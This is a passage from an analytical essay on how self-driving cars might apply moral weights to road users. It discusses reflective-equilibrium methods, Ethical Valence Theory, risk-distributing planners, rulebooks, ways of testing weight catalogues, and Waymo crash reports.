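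Carmakers are in a similar position. Evans and colleagues want a car's ethics to be acceptable enough for people to trust and moral enough not to copy their worst inclinations. But in their Ethical Valence Theory, unelected designers choose the principle on which the car acts.

Savulescu and colleagues propose a compromise, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, one person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. The collective version starts with the public's judgements. Researchers remove answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions or on the respondent's mood, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Deliberators then test the remaining preferences against several ethical theories. A preference gains support from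 each theory it fits, but should not shape policy if it conflicts with most reasonable theories. Citizens' juries discuss the results, then policymakers discuss them with expert advice, and the resulting policy goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues try this on four preferences, the last of which comes from other research:

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
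|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Needs more evidence |

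Contractualism here means choosing a rule without knowing which person in the crash you will be. Someone in that position would want the car to save the larger group, because she is more likely to be in it. On a strict Kantian view, the car should toss a coin between one person and five, so that everyone has an equal chance. Hardly anyone accepts this, and in a study about intensive care, only two of 109 participants chose the coin. But participants tended to prefer a coin toss when two patients' life expectancies differed only slightly, such as 40 and 41 years. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that only large differences in age might count.

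They note that people without disabilities are poor at predicting how they would feel with one, and that many disabled people report high satisfaction with life. The public's preference may therefore rest on a factual mistake. They think that permanent unconsciousness might still be relevant, but permanently unconscious people don't cross roads, so practically nothing in the disability entry applies to a car.

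The verdict on sex is convincing, but the other verdicts are less secure. Savulescu and colleagues are reasonably confident that the Moral Machine's data pass the screening. Yet most Americans and Britons no longer favoured children when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer, so the preference for the young may fail the screening before any theory is applied. Utilitarianism and contractualism may also be too similar to count as independent support, since Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite a finding that people who don't know which position they will occupy often choose as utilitarians would.

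Contractualists also disagree among themselves. Contissa and colleagues discuss a crash in which staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% risk. Derek Leben's algorithm, based on John Rawls's theory, protects whoever is worst off, so the car swerves. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the four has a 45% risk of death if the car swerves and about 23% if it doesn't, so Contissa and colleagues think that person should prefer the car to stay on course.

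Savulescu and colleagues admit that the method has no ready answer when some moral theories support a common preference and others reject it. Age is one such case, and it is where a panel most needs help. The method also gives no numbers, so a panel could use it to justify considering how many people are at risk, but not to decide how much a cyclist's risk should count against a passenger's. In such cases, equal weights are the safest starting point, because anyone who would lose from an unequal weight can fairly demand a reason for it.

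The method does show how experts can legitimately overrule a majority. Savulescu and colleagues note that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public helped make it, for example by electing the lawmakers. A panel can therefore advise against a popular entry and publish its reasons, but a legislature should make the final decision.

### Crossing a border

Suppose a car drives from country A, which gives children a weight of 1.5, into country B, which forbids any weight based on age. On each side of the border, it passes through a narrow street with a child on one pavement and an adult on the other. The child's risk of serious injury is 4 in a million if the car drives nearer the child, and the adult's is 5 in a million if it drives nearer the adult.

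| | Weighted risk near the child | Weighted risk near the adult | The car drives nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 5 | The adult |
| Country B | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 | The child |

Only one number in the catalogue changes, and the car still slows down for children in both countries because of its predictions. Ullrich and colleagues suggest switching models at borders, but replacing a whole learned model could alter the car's driving in many other ways, and engineers would have to test all of them.

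The car also needs a rule for when to switch weights. If it switched as its front wheels crossed the border, it might change course while passing someone. It would be better to use the weight that applies where each possible collision would happen, a location the planner has to predict anyway. The car would then take the border into account before reaching it.

Ullrich and colleagues leave open who should pay for and be responsible for each country's version. The clearest division would make a public authority in each country responsible for its weights, and the manufacturer responsible for using the right ones in the right place. If the car hit the child in country B while using country A's weights, the manufacturer would be at fault for the error, even if country A's weights had made the child safer. The car should record its location, the catalogue version and the weights it used, so investigators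 can check. The passenger chose none of these, so should not be liable for them, which is another advantage over the knob.

Passengers should learn about the change when they book or enter a destination, in a sentence such as "In country B, this car gives pedestrians of all ages the same weight." A warning at the border would come too late for them to act on it. They should also be told if their own weight changes, since that affects the risk they accept. The child and the adult on the pavement won't see these notices, so both countries should publish their entries where anyone can read them.

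Neighbouring countries could solve the border problem by agreeing on a rule, but sharing Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics might not be enough. The ban is part of a 2021 law that Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says led the world in regulating these vehicles. It covers only unavoidable harm, so two countries could both adopt it and still disagree about how much room a car should leave a child on an ordinary street.

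## Using the weights when the car chooses a path

Once a country has settled its entries, engineers still have to decide how the planner will apply them, and that decision can matter as much as the entries. In a worked example from the Ethical Valence Theory, two cars use the same ranking of road users in the same crash, but one hits a pedestrian and the other hits a wall.

### From a crash to a number

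In the 2020 version of the theory by Evans and colleagues, the car makes ethical calculations only in emergencies. It has three duties: to keep its passengers' lives out of danger, to keep other people's lives out of danger, and to obey traffic rules. If every available action breaches one of these duties, the car stops its usual planning and compares harms. Protecting people takes priority over obeying traffic rules when the two conflict.

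The harm to each road user is

harm = vulnerability constant × change in velocity

The change in velocity is how much the crash speeds a person up or slows them down. When two cars collide, the software assumes that they move together afterwards, so the lighter car undergoes the larger change. It assumes that a car hitting a pedestrian keeps its speed and throws the pedestrian forward at that speed, and that a car hitting a wall stops.

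The vulnerability constant is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a serious injury. It is 1.11 when *p* is 10% and 2 when *p* is 50%. Evans and colleagues also set limits, typically at a 10% chance of serious injury, above which a collision counts as severe. The limit is 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for a frontal car crash, and there are other limits for side and rear impacts.

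The car may not manage the manoeuvre it chooses. In the example, it has an 80% chance of performing the chosen manoeuvre and a 10% chance of performing each of the two neighbouring ones instead. The sharpest swerves have only one neighbour, so they succeed 90% of the time. Averaging the harm over these outcomes gives the expected harm.

The car then looks up each road user in the ranking by age and road-user type, where young pedestrians come first and adults in vehicles come last. (German law would forbid this ranking in such a crash.) Finally, a moral profile settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. Evans and colleagues give two:

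- Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's own passengers, as long as the risk to someone who ranks above them is not severe.

### The same crash at two speeds

A car carrying a child and two adults can swerve left into an oncoming car, drive straight into a child on foot, or swerve right into a wall. The oncoming car is carrying a child and an elderly person. The child on foot ranks first in priority. The people in the oncoming car rank second and the car's own passengers third, because an elderly passenger outranks a younger adult.

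| Speed | The car hits | Expected harm to its passengers | Expected harm in the other car | Expected harm to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | Other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | Other car | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

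Hitting the pedestrian does not itself harm the passengers. The figure of 2.46 comes from the chance of hitting the other car (harm 8.77) or the wall (harm 15.80) by mistake: 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46.

At 15 m/s, all three collisions exceed the limits for severe injury. Under risk-averse altruism, the car may now put its passengers first, so it picks the lowest figure in their column and hits the pedestrian. Under threshold egoism, it has to protect the people who rank above its passengers, so it hits the wall.

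At 7.5 m/s, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the choices reverse. The altruistic car hits the wall to minimise harm to the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian to minimise harm to its passengers.

The pedestrian's top rank gives no protection at 15 m/s because the altruistic profile uses the ranking only when some action avoids severe harm. When no action does, the car ignores the ranking and compares only how much each action would harm its own passengers, so whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child makes no difference to its choice. The ranking also gives only an order, so the car cannot use it to determine whether sparing the pedestrian 11 units of expected harm justifies 10 more units for its passengers.

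It is hard to see who would want this result. The altruistic car spares the pedestrian at a speed they would probably survive, but hits them at a speed that could easily kill. The switch is also abrupt. The car accepts hitting the wall at 7.7 m/s, but if it would hit the wall at 7.8 m/s, it drives into the pedestrian instead.

The harm figures have problems too. Dividing the harm by the change in velocity gives a vulnerability constant of about 1.11 both for the pedestrian and for the passengers hitting the wall at 15 m/s. The formula therefore treats a pedestrian struck at 14 m/s as hardly more vulnerable than passengers whose car hits a wall at that speed. Evans and colleagues admit that the constant is an imperfect approximation. They also give the swerves a 90% chance of success when calculating harm to others but 80% when calculating harm to the car's passengers. Using 90% throughout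 would raise the passengers' expected harm in the 15 m/s wall crash from 12.64 to 14.22 but would not change any choice in the example.

### Replacing the ranks with weights

In their 2023 revision, Evans and colleagues turn valences into numerical weights. Under one of their new rules for unavoidable collisions, the car multiplies each road user's expected harm by a weight and picks the action with the lowest total. They don't rework the old example, but the rule can be applied to its figures. With equal weights at 15 m/s, the totals are 23.71 for hitting the other car, 16.71 for the pedestrian and 14.21 for the wall. The car would hit the wall, as it would at 7.5 m/s. It would hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s only if its passengers had a weight above about 1.25.

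Everyone in a car is counted as a single road user in these totals. If the car's three passengers and the two people in the other car are counted separately, with the same weights, the totals become 52.87, 23.31 and 39.49, and the car hits the pedestrian at either speed. A catalogue therefore has to specify whether an entry applies to a vehicle or to each person in it, and the planner needs the number of people in each vehicle.

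Another of the new rules draws on John Rawls and minimises the largest expected harm to anyone. It also requires the car to keep obeying traffic rules in an emergency and never to endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving onto a pavement. In the 15 m/s example, the largest harms are 15.12, 12.57 and 12.64. If the car compared only these, it would hit the pedestrian because of a difference of 0.07, which is much smaller than the error in the passengers' figure. Evans and colleagues use the valences to choose when nobody's harm can be reduced to an acceptable level, and here that would favour the pedestrian.

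The larger change in 2023 concerns ordinary driving. The planner gives each possible next state a reward and looks for the actions with the highest total reward over time. In simplified form, the reward when there is no collision is

reward = progress − traffic-rule penalty − sum of (weight × closeness penalty)

The closeness penalty grows as the car and another road user converge. In an invented example, a car can pass a cyclist at speed or slow down first:

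| | Pass at speed | Slow down first |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 7 |
| Closeness penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Reward if the cyclist's weight is 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Reward if the cyclist's weight is 2 | 2 | 3 |

The car slows down once the cyclist's weight exceeds 1.5.

If an action leads to a collision, the reward is instead a fixed penalty times the weight. This penalty is the same for a gentle bump as for a fatal impact, because the harm formula applies only when every action ends in a crash. It would be better to use the formula throughout, so that the planner penalises a fatal impact more than a gentle bump.

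### Five principles in one planner

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses a harm estimate throughout. Its harm scale stops at 1, whereas harm in the Ethical Valence Theory has no upper limit. Mass makes a large difference to the result. If a 15-tonne lorry hits a 1.5-tonne car, the car undergoes about 91% of the combined change in velocity.

The planner combines five ethical principles:

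| Principle | How the planner applies it |
|---|---|
| Maximum acceptable risk | Excludes a path above the limit if a valid path exists |
| Lowest overall risk | Adds the average risk to all road users |
| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off | Adds the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who helped create the danger |

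The last four make up the risk cost:

risk cost = *B* × average risk + *E* × average difference + *M* × (greatest harm)^γ − *B* × responsibility discount

Here *B*, *E* and *M* set the importance of each principle. Values for possible harm are much larger than those for risk because they leave out probability, so the exponent γ shrinks them. With γ at 10, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001. When no valid path exists, the planner uses only the risk cost and leaves out lost time and discomfort.

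The responsibility discount acts as a moral weight. Someone with a responsibility of 0.3 has 30% of their risk subtracted, so they count as 0.7 of a person in the overall risk. The planner can apply the discount to road users who break traffic rules or who had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. It also applies a small discount to motor vehicles because their mass makes the road more dangerous. The planner therefore already contains a few catalogue entries, although Geisslinger and colleagues don't describe them that way.

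The cost formula in their 2022 preprint divides the overall risk by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility discount. With four road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.5 would add a quarter of their risk to the cost but subtract half of it, so the car could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their choice of weights prevents this, but it does so only if both terms are divided by the same number.

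The equality principle has a deeper problem. Suppose two paths differ only in the risk to the car's occupant, and *B* and *E* are both 1:

| Risk per thousand | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 | 4 |
| Occupant | 1 | 2 |
| Average risk | 2.5 | 3 |
| Difference in risk | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the two | 5.5 | 5 |

Path 2 has the lower cost, although it is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers criticise equality for favouring such outcomes, which they call the levelling-down objection. Making *E* less than half of *B* would prevent this result, but Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulation. They present those settings only as an example and want public agreement on the final values.

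TUM (2023), the researchers' university, announced the planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios from towns, country roads and motorways, and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

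The ethical planner kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish planner did, and it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less risk. The simulated crashes supported this less clearly, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

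A panel that adds its own weights to this planner should check which road users the other principles already favour. Equality and priority for the worst-off both favour cyclists, because cyclists usually face the highest risk and the greatest possible harm. Giving cyclists a weight of 2 would add to that existing priority.

### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues estimates all the risks from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and moves in front of it. The car has been tracking the other vehicle, so it calculates a low risk. But the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may be about to change lanes.

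Their planner, published in February 2026, therefore calculates two risks for each encounter. One depends on how uncertain the car is about the other road user's movements, and the other on how uncertain that road user probably is about the car's. The risks can also differ in severity, since a collision between a car and a cyclist hurts the cyclist far more. The planner can minimise the car's own risks (the egoistic setting), other people's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), while trying to keep to its route and speed.

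The test scenarios were 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from an American highway. The researchers ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle.

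The altruistic setting, which gave the worst overall results, also made the car hesitant. At T-junctions with high uncertainty, the altruistic car covered an average of 46 metres, compared with 52 for the egoistic one. Yet it was also closer to the nearest vehicle, at an average of 3.6 metres compared with 4.1.

These figures mostly describe a car turning at a junction, and they depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers set by hand. The researchers note that models of how well other people can predict a car are at an early stage. They also simplified the severity calculation, which probably makes the two perspectives look more alike than they are.

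The planner can respond to some kinds of vulnerability without a moral weight. For example, a blind pedestrian with a guide dog has less information about where the car is going. If the car recognises this, its estimate of the pedestrian's risk rises and it leaves more room.

### Rulebooks

All these planners add costs together. A rulebook instead ranks its rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the version they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

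Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, this might be the number of seconds spent above the limit, and for a rule against hurting people, it might be the energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. To compare two paths, the planner starts with the highest rule and chooses the path that violates it less. It moves down to the next rule only if the paths tie. A car will therefore cross a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle, however badly the crossing violates the lower rule.

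Several rules can share a level. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with four rules on three levels, in which a path that breaks a middle-level rule is preferred to one that breaks the top rule. If two paths break rules on the same level, the method in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares how badly they break them. If the scores are equal, it compares the paths on lower levels.

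Censi and colleagues tested a harder case on their research car. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed.

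Staying in lane may be right, because the driver in the other lane had done nothing wrong. But this result came from a rule about fault, and a company has its own reasons to avoid liability. A panel should be able to defend the rule to the people who would be hurt by the harder impact. The test also shows that an "unavoidable" collision can be artificial, since emergency braking of 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in less than 7 metres.

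NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They wanted national regulations to set the safety and liability priorities after public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule its own risk limit, so that tiny differences in an already low risk don't determine the car's path. All paths below the limit count as equally good under that rule, so the planner can use lower-priority rules to choose between them. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner picks the one that exceeds it least.

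Each rule can also use its own measure of risk. Suppose one path has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 0.9, and another has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 0.1. Their expected harms are nearly equal, at 0.009 and 0.010. But if the rule uses the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, the figures are 0.9 and 0.1, and the second path is far better. A panel could reasonably use this stricter measure for injuries and the ordinary average for delays.

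Rulebooks can include weights, because Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules on the same level into a weighted sum. The top level could then add up each person's risk of injury, multiplied by the catalogue's weights, with traffic rules below it and comfort at the bottom. That matches the order Suryana and colleagues derived from their experts. The risk limit should apply to each person separately, because a limit on the total would be harder to meet on a crowded pavement than on a quiet one, even if each pedestrian were equally safe.

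### Cars that learn to drive end to end

An end-to-end system uses one learned model to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands, so it may have no step at which to look up a weight. Evans and colleagues mention end-to-end planning only in passing, and the planners in this section all have hand-written costs or rules. The uses of a catalogue in an end-to-end system are therefore mostly inferred. The catalogue could help to train the system, check its output or test it.

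Engineers could train the model with a reward like the one in the 2023 version of the Ethical Valence Theory. The simulator's data records which pedestrians are children, so the software can apply the right weight during training even if the finished model never labels pedestrians. The model would learn to drive differently around pedestrians with whatever features distinguish children in the simulator.

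A model trained with a weight of 2 for some road users may not give them that weight on the road. If only one simulated pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, doubling the penalty for endangering wheelchair users barely changes the total reward, and the model may learn nothing from it. Engineers can add more wheelchair users to the simulation, but they still have to measure how the model treats them. If the weights depend on age, the model might learn to respond to height instead. And if the law requires equal weights in unavoidable crashes, nobody can confirm from the model's parameters that it has learned them.

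A model that learns by imitating human drivers has no penalty for the weights to multiply. Engineers could instead use the expert ratings that Ullrich and colleagues proposed in 2025, and give the experts the catalogue as a guide. An expert who marks a path down would have to name the catalogue entry it violates, which would record the reasons that a rating alone leaves out.

Using the catalogue to check the output would suit a system with a separate checking layer, like the one Waymo described in 2025 and 2026. The weights can be used to set risk limits. If the highest acceptable risk to an adult is 2 in a million, a weight of 2 for a child would lower the child's limit to 1 in a million. The checker can apply these limits without tracing how the model chose the path, but it needs its own reliable way to recognise children. If it relies on the same cameras and training data as the model,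 both may miss the same child.

Wongpiromsarn's method looks suited to this job because it treats the risk calculation as a black box. It tries possible plans, discards those that cannot be the best, and calculates how far its choice might be from the best one. To do this, it needs a limit on how much the risk can change when the plan changes slightly. In traffic that limit could be very large, because stopping half a metre later can turn a near miss into a collision. The method has been tried on an artificial problem and a simulated motorway merge, which are very different from driving on a residential street.

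Testing is the easiest use to adopt because it doesn't require the system to work in any particular way. An observer can apply a rulebook by measuring outcomes from outside the system, and can apply a catalogue the same way. Each entry would become a pair of scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether a child or an adult is standing at the kerb. Yoldas and colleagues did something similar in 2026 with their written descriptions of pedestrians.

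Such tests can estimate the weight a learned system uses in practice. Suppose testers gradually raise the risk to the occupant, and the car stops moving away from a cyclist when the occupant's risk reaches 1.4 times the cyclist's. The car is then driving as if the cyclist had a weight of 1.4. If the catalogue's weight is 2, the training has given the cyclist too little weight. This result holds only for scenes like those in the test.

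An output check could not fix that shortfall. It blocks paths that are too dangerous, but leaving a cyclist either one metre or one and a half metres of space may be well within the limit. To get the extra half metre, engineers would have to change the training and then measure the gap again.

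## Testing and revising the catalogue

Measuring how much room a car leaves a cyclist shows whether the car follows its catalogue, but not whether a cyclist weight of 2 was a good idea. "Valid" could mean at least five things here, and each needs its own test:

| What "valid" could mean | Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with each other | Members judge the same cases separately, before discussing them | Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | Below 0.67 |
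| People give the same answer later | Ask again a week later, in a different order | Share of answers that change sides | More than 10% change on the cases the entry has to decide |
| The weights predict new choices | Set aside whole questions and fit the weights to the rest | Share of the missing choices that the weights predict | No better than a crude rule, such as "choose the milder injury" |
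| The car behaves as intended | Change one detail of a simulated scene | Share of paired scenes in which the car responds as the entry requires | A forbidden characteristic changes whom the car hits |
| The behaviour is morally defensible | People who would lose from the entry hear the reason for it and reply | A written list of objections and answers, with no score | A serious objection that nobody can answer |

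Researchers use the 0.67 threshold by convention, and the other thresholds are suggestions. An entry can easily pass one test and fail another. Ten engineers may agree on an entry because they all drive to work, and a judgement that stays stable over time may still be a prejudice.

Agreement in the choice experiment by Gros and colleagues was only 0.29. They know of no earlier study of moral choices for self-driving cars that reported such a figure, and they attribute the low agreement to real differences in values. They are probably right, but then their single set of weights is a compromise that few participants may hold. They suggest looking for subgroups that agree more closely, which would at least show a panel which groups' views are overruled when the average is used.

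Disagreement about what an entry means is a clearer fault than disagreement about its weight. For *AutoMT* (2025), a system that turns traffic rules into driving tests, three experts rated how well each test matched its rule. Panel members could similarly look at 20 scenes and say which entry applies to each. If they disagree, the wording needs revising before anyone debates the weight.

The weights by Gros and colleagues predicted 63.8% of choices, but mostly on questions for which the models' training data already included other people's answers, so the prediction test in the table has yet to be done.

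### Asking the same people again

Surveys about self-driving cars usually ask each question once. When researchers repeat moral questions, a noticeable share of people change sides within days.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to remember. An average of 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not" on a scale from 1 to 7, and these moved by about half the scale. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

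A changed rating can be an improvement, but few of these participants seem to have had new reasons for changing theirs. In a third round, those who had changed their ratings before were more likely to change them again, whereas people persuaded by an argument would probably have kept their new ratings. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

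People's answers are much more stable in easy cases than in controversial ones. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. When more than 90% of participants agreed, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because one of the paper's two studies made participants confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

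In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar range, 6% to 20%, among 404 people who also chose between kidney patients. They fitted a model to each person's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and for the least stable group it generally rose over time. Other participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

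None of these studies asked about self-driving cars, though trolley dilemmas come close. But some participants in the experiment by Gros and colleagues admitted they might answer the same question differently another time. Gros and colleagues cite the fact that people switched options between consecutive questions 56% of the time. This shows that participants didn't keep pressing the same button, but random clicking between two options would give about 50%.

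Changed answers affect a weight more when fewer people set it. If 100 people split 60 to 40 and eight switch in each direction, the split stays the same. In a panel of ten where each member has a 14% chance of switching, the chance that at least one does is about 78%, and two switches can reverse a vote of six to four. A panel should therefore vote twice, a week apart, and treat an entry as undecided if the result changes.

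### Whether a dilemma can have a right answer

Even perfectly stable answers would not show whether a car acts well. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring a system's answers. Some researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as benchmarks, and the Moral Machine's data could serve as the answer key. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using dilemmas this way is a category mistake.

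His argument starts from the purpose of dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion, because people have fewer fixed opinions about trams. Philosophers vary such a case until people's intuitions change, then try to explain the change. They conclude that if you have these intuitions, a particular principle explains why, but this doesn't establish that the intuitions are correct. Dilemmas are designed to be hard, so they have no known correct answer unless somebody has already shown which moral theory is right.

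If a car made the same choice as most Moral Machine players in 95% of dilemmas, its 95% score would measure only its agreement with those players. LaCroix worries that companies could present such a score as proof that their cars are ethical.

LaCroix objects that researchers measure public opinion and present the result as a fact about ethics. Someone who believes there are no moral facts might reply that public agreement is the closest thing to a right answer. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses his point. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, propose talking about values instead of ethics, because that makes people specify which values a system follows and whose they are.

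LaCroix's argument is convincing for hard cases, but a test can also include easy ones. If a car hits a pedestrian when it could safely have hit a wild boar instead, it has made a mistake on nearly any moral theory. Such a test can reveal a serious fault, although passing it proves very little.

A catalogue gives testers a limited answer key. If age must not count in an unavoidable crash under an entry, replacing a child with an adult shouldn't change whom the car hits. Testers can check this without knowing whether the rule is right. They should then report, for example, that the car followed version 3 of the catalogue in 98% of scenes, not that it is 98% ethical, because a car could score 100% by following a cruel catalogue.

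Consistency tests therefore cannot replace the moral argument about the entries. But that argument has little practical effect unless cars follow the catalogue, and the tests can show whether they do.

### A pedestrian and a boar

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried something similar in simulation. They used metamorphic testing, which requires a rule for how the answers to related scenes should compare, but not a correct answer for any single scene. Their four rules were that personal characteristics such as age should make no difference, that people should come before animals, that the car should hit the smaller group, and that it should be more likely to hit a pedestrian who is breaking traffic rules than one who is obeying them.

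Researchers tested the driving system built into a commercial simulator at speeds too high for it to stop in time, such as 100 km/h. When a woman was ahead and a girl was in the left lane, the system tended to hit the girl. When a pedestrian and a boar were on a crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

The system may be swerving left without distinguishing between the figures, so these results don't show that it favours women over girls or boars over people. Testers can check by swapping the positions of the two figures. If the car then hits the woman, the lane determined the outcome. A system that can't distinguish a person from a boar still fails the test, but it needs better recognition or a new rule, since correcting a weight would not help.

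Tang and colleagues' rules are also moral choices. Their fairness rule requires the car to drive identically whatever a pedestrian's age, so a car that slowed down for children would fail. Their rule about traffic violations would count against small children who aren't to blame. A panel could keep the method and replace these rules with its own entries.

### Changing one weight

A panel also needs to know how much the result depends on the exact number it chose. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that can overtake a cyclist or stay behind, with four possible paths. Each path gets a score for how well it suits the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. When all three had equal weight, overtaking through a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker priority made staying behind the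 best option. Near the boundaries between preferred paths, small changes in the weights were enough to change the result.

To test a cyclist weight of 2, engineers could simulate 1,000 encounters, change only that weight and count how many decisions change. These figures are invented:

| Cyclist weight | Decisions changed on a wide residential street | Decisions changed on a narrow road with oncoming traffic |
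|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 22 | 241 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 128 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 8 | 117 |
| 2.4 | 19 | 226 |

Suppose the panel has decided in advance that a 10% change in the weight may alter at most 5% of decisions. The entry passes on the residential street, where fewer than 1% of decisions change, but fails on the narrow road, where about 12% change, so relying on it there is unsafe.

The narrow road is more sensitive to the weight because the occupant's risk there is often about twice the cyclist's, and a weight of 2 changes the decision at that ratio.

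Engineers should report how much risk each changed decision moves, and to whom, as well as the number of changed decisions, because some changes are much more serious than others. Suppose a car must choose between a risk of 2 in a million to a cyclist and a risk of 3.8 in a million to its occupant. Lowering the cyclist's weight from 2 to 1.8 moves the danger from the occupant to the cyclist. If the risks were 200 and 380 in a million, the change would matter 100 times as much, but the table would still show one changed decision.

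The panel should vary the weight across the whole range that its evidence allows. If answers from the passenger's and the cyclist's points of view imply weights of 1.4 and 2.6, testing only 1.8 to 2.2 is too narrow.

A sensitive weight may be correct, but nobody knows a moral weight precisely enough to be sure it should be 2 rather than 1.8, which gives different results. The panel could ask people specifically about narrow roads, write a separate entry for them, or use equal weights until it has better evidence. If raising the weight from 2 to 4 changes nothing anywhere, the panel can probably delete the entry.

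### Learning from incidents

Simulations leave things out, so the panel also needs evidence from real roads. Waymo reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, crashes in which someone goes to hospital. For each crash, the panel should ask whether a different moral weight could have changed the outcome.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo had slowed to a stop when another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck the front of the stationary robotaxi. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The robotaxi had already stopped, as any sensible catalogue would require.

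Later that month in Los Angeles, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo robotaxi, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two people in the robotaxi reported less serious injuries. The robotaxi's weights could not have helped the pedestrian, because the other car hit the pedestrian first. The weights could have affected the outcome for the robotaxi's passengers only if it had time to move aside and moving would have endangered someone else.

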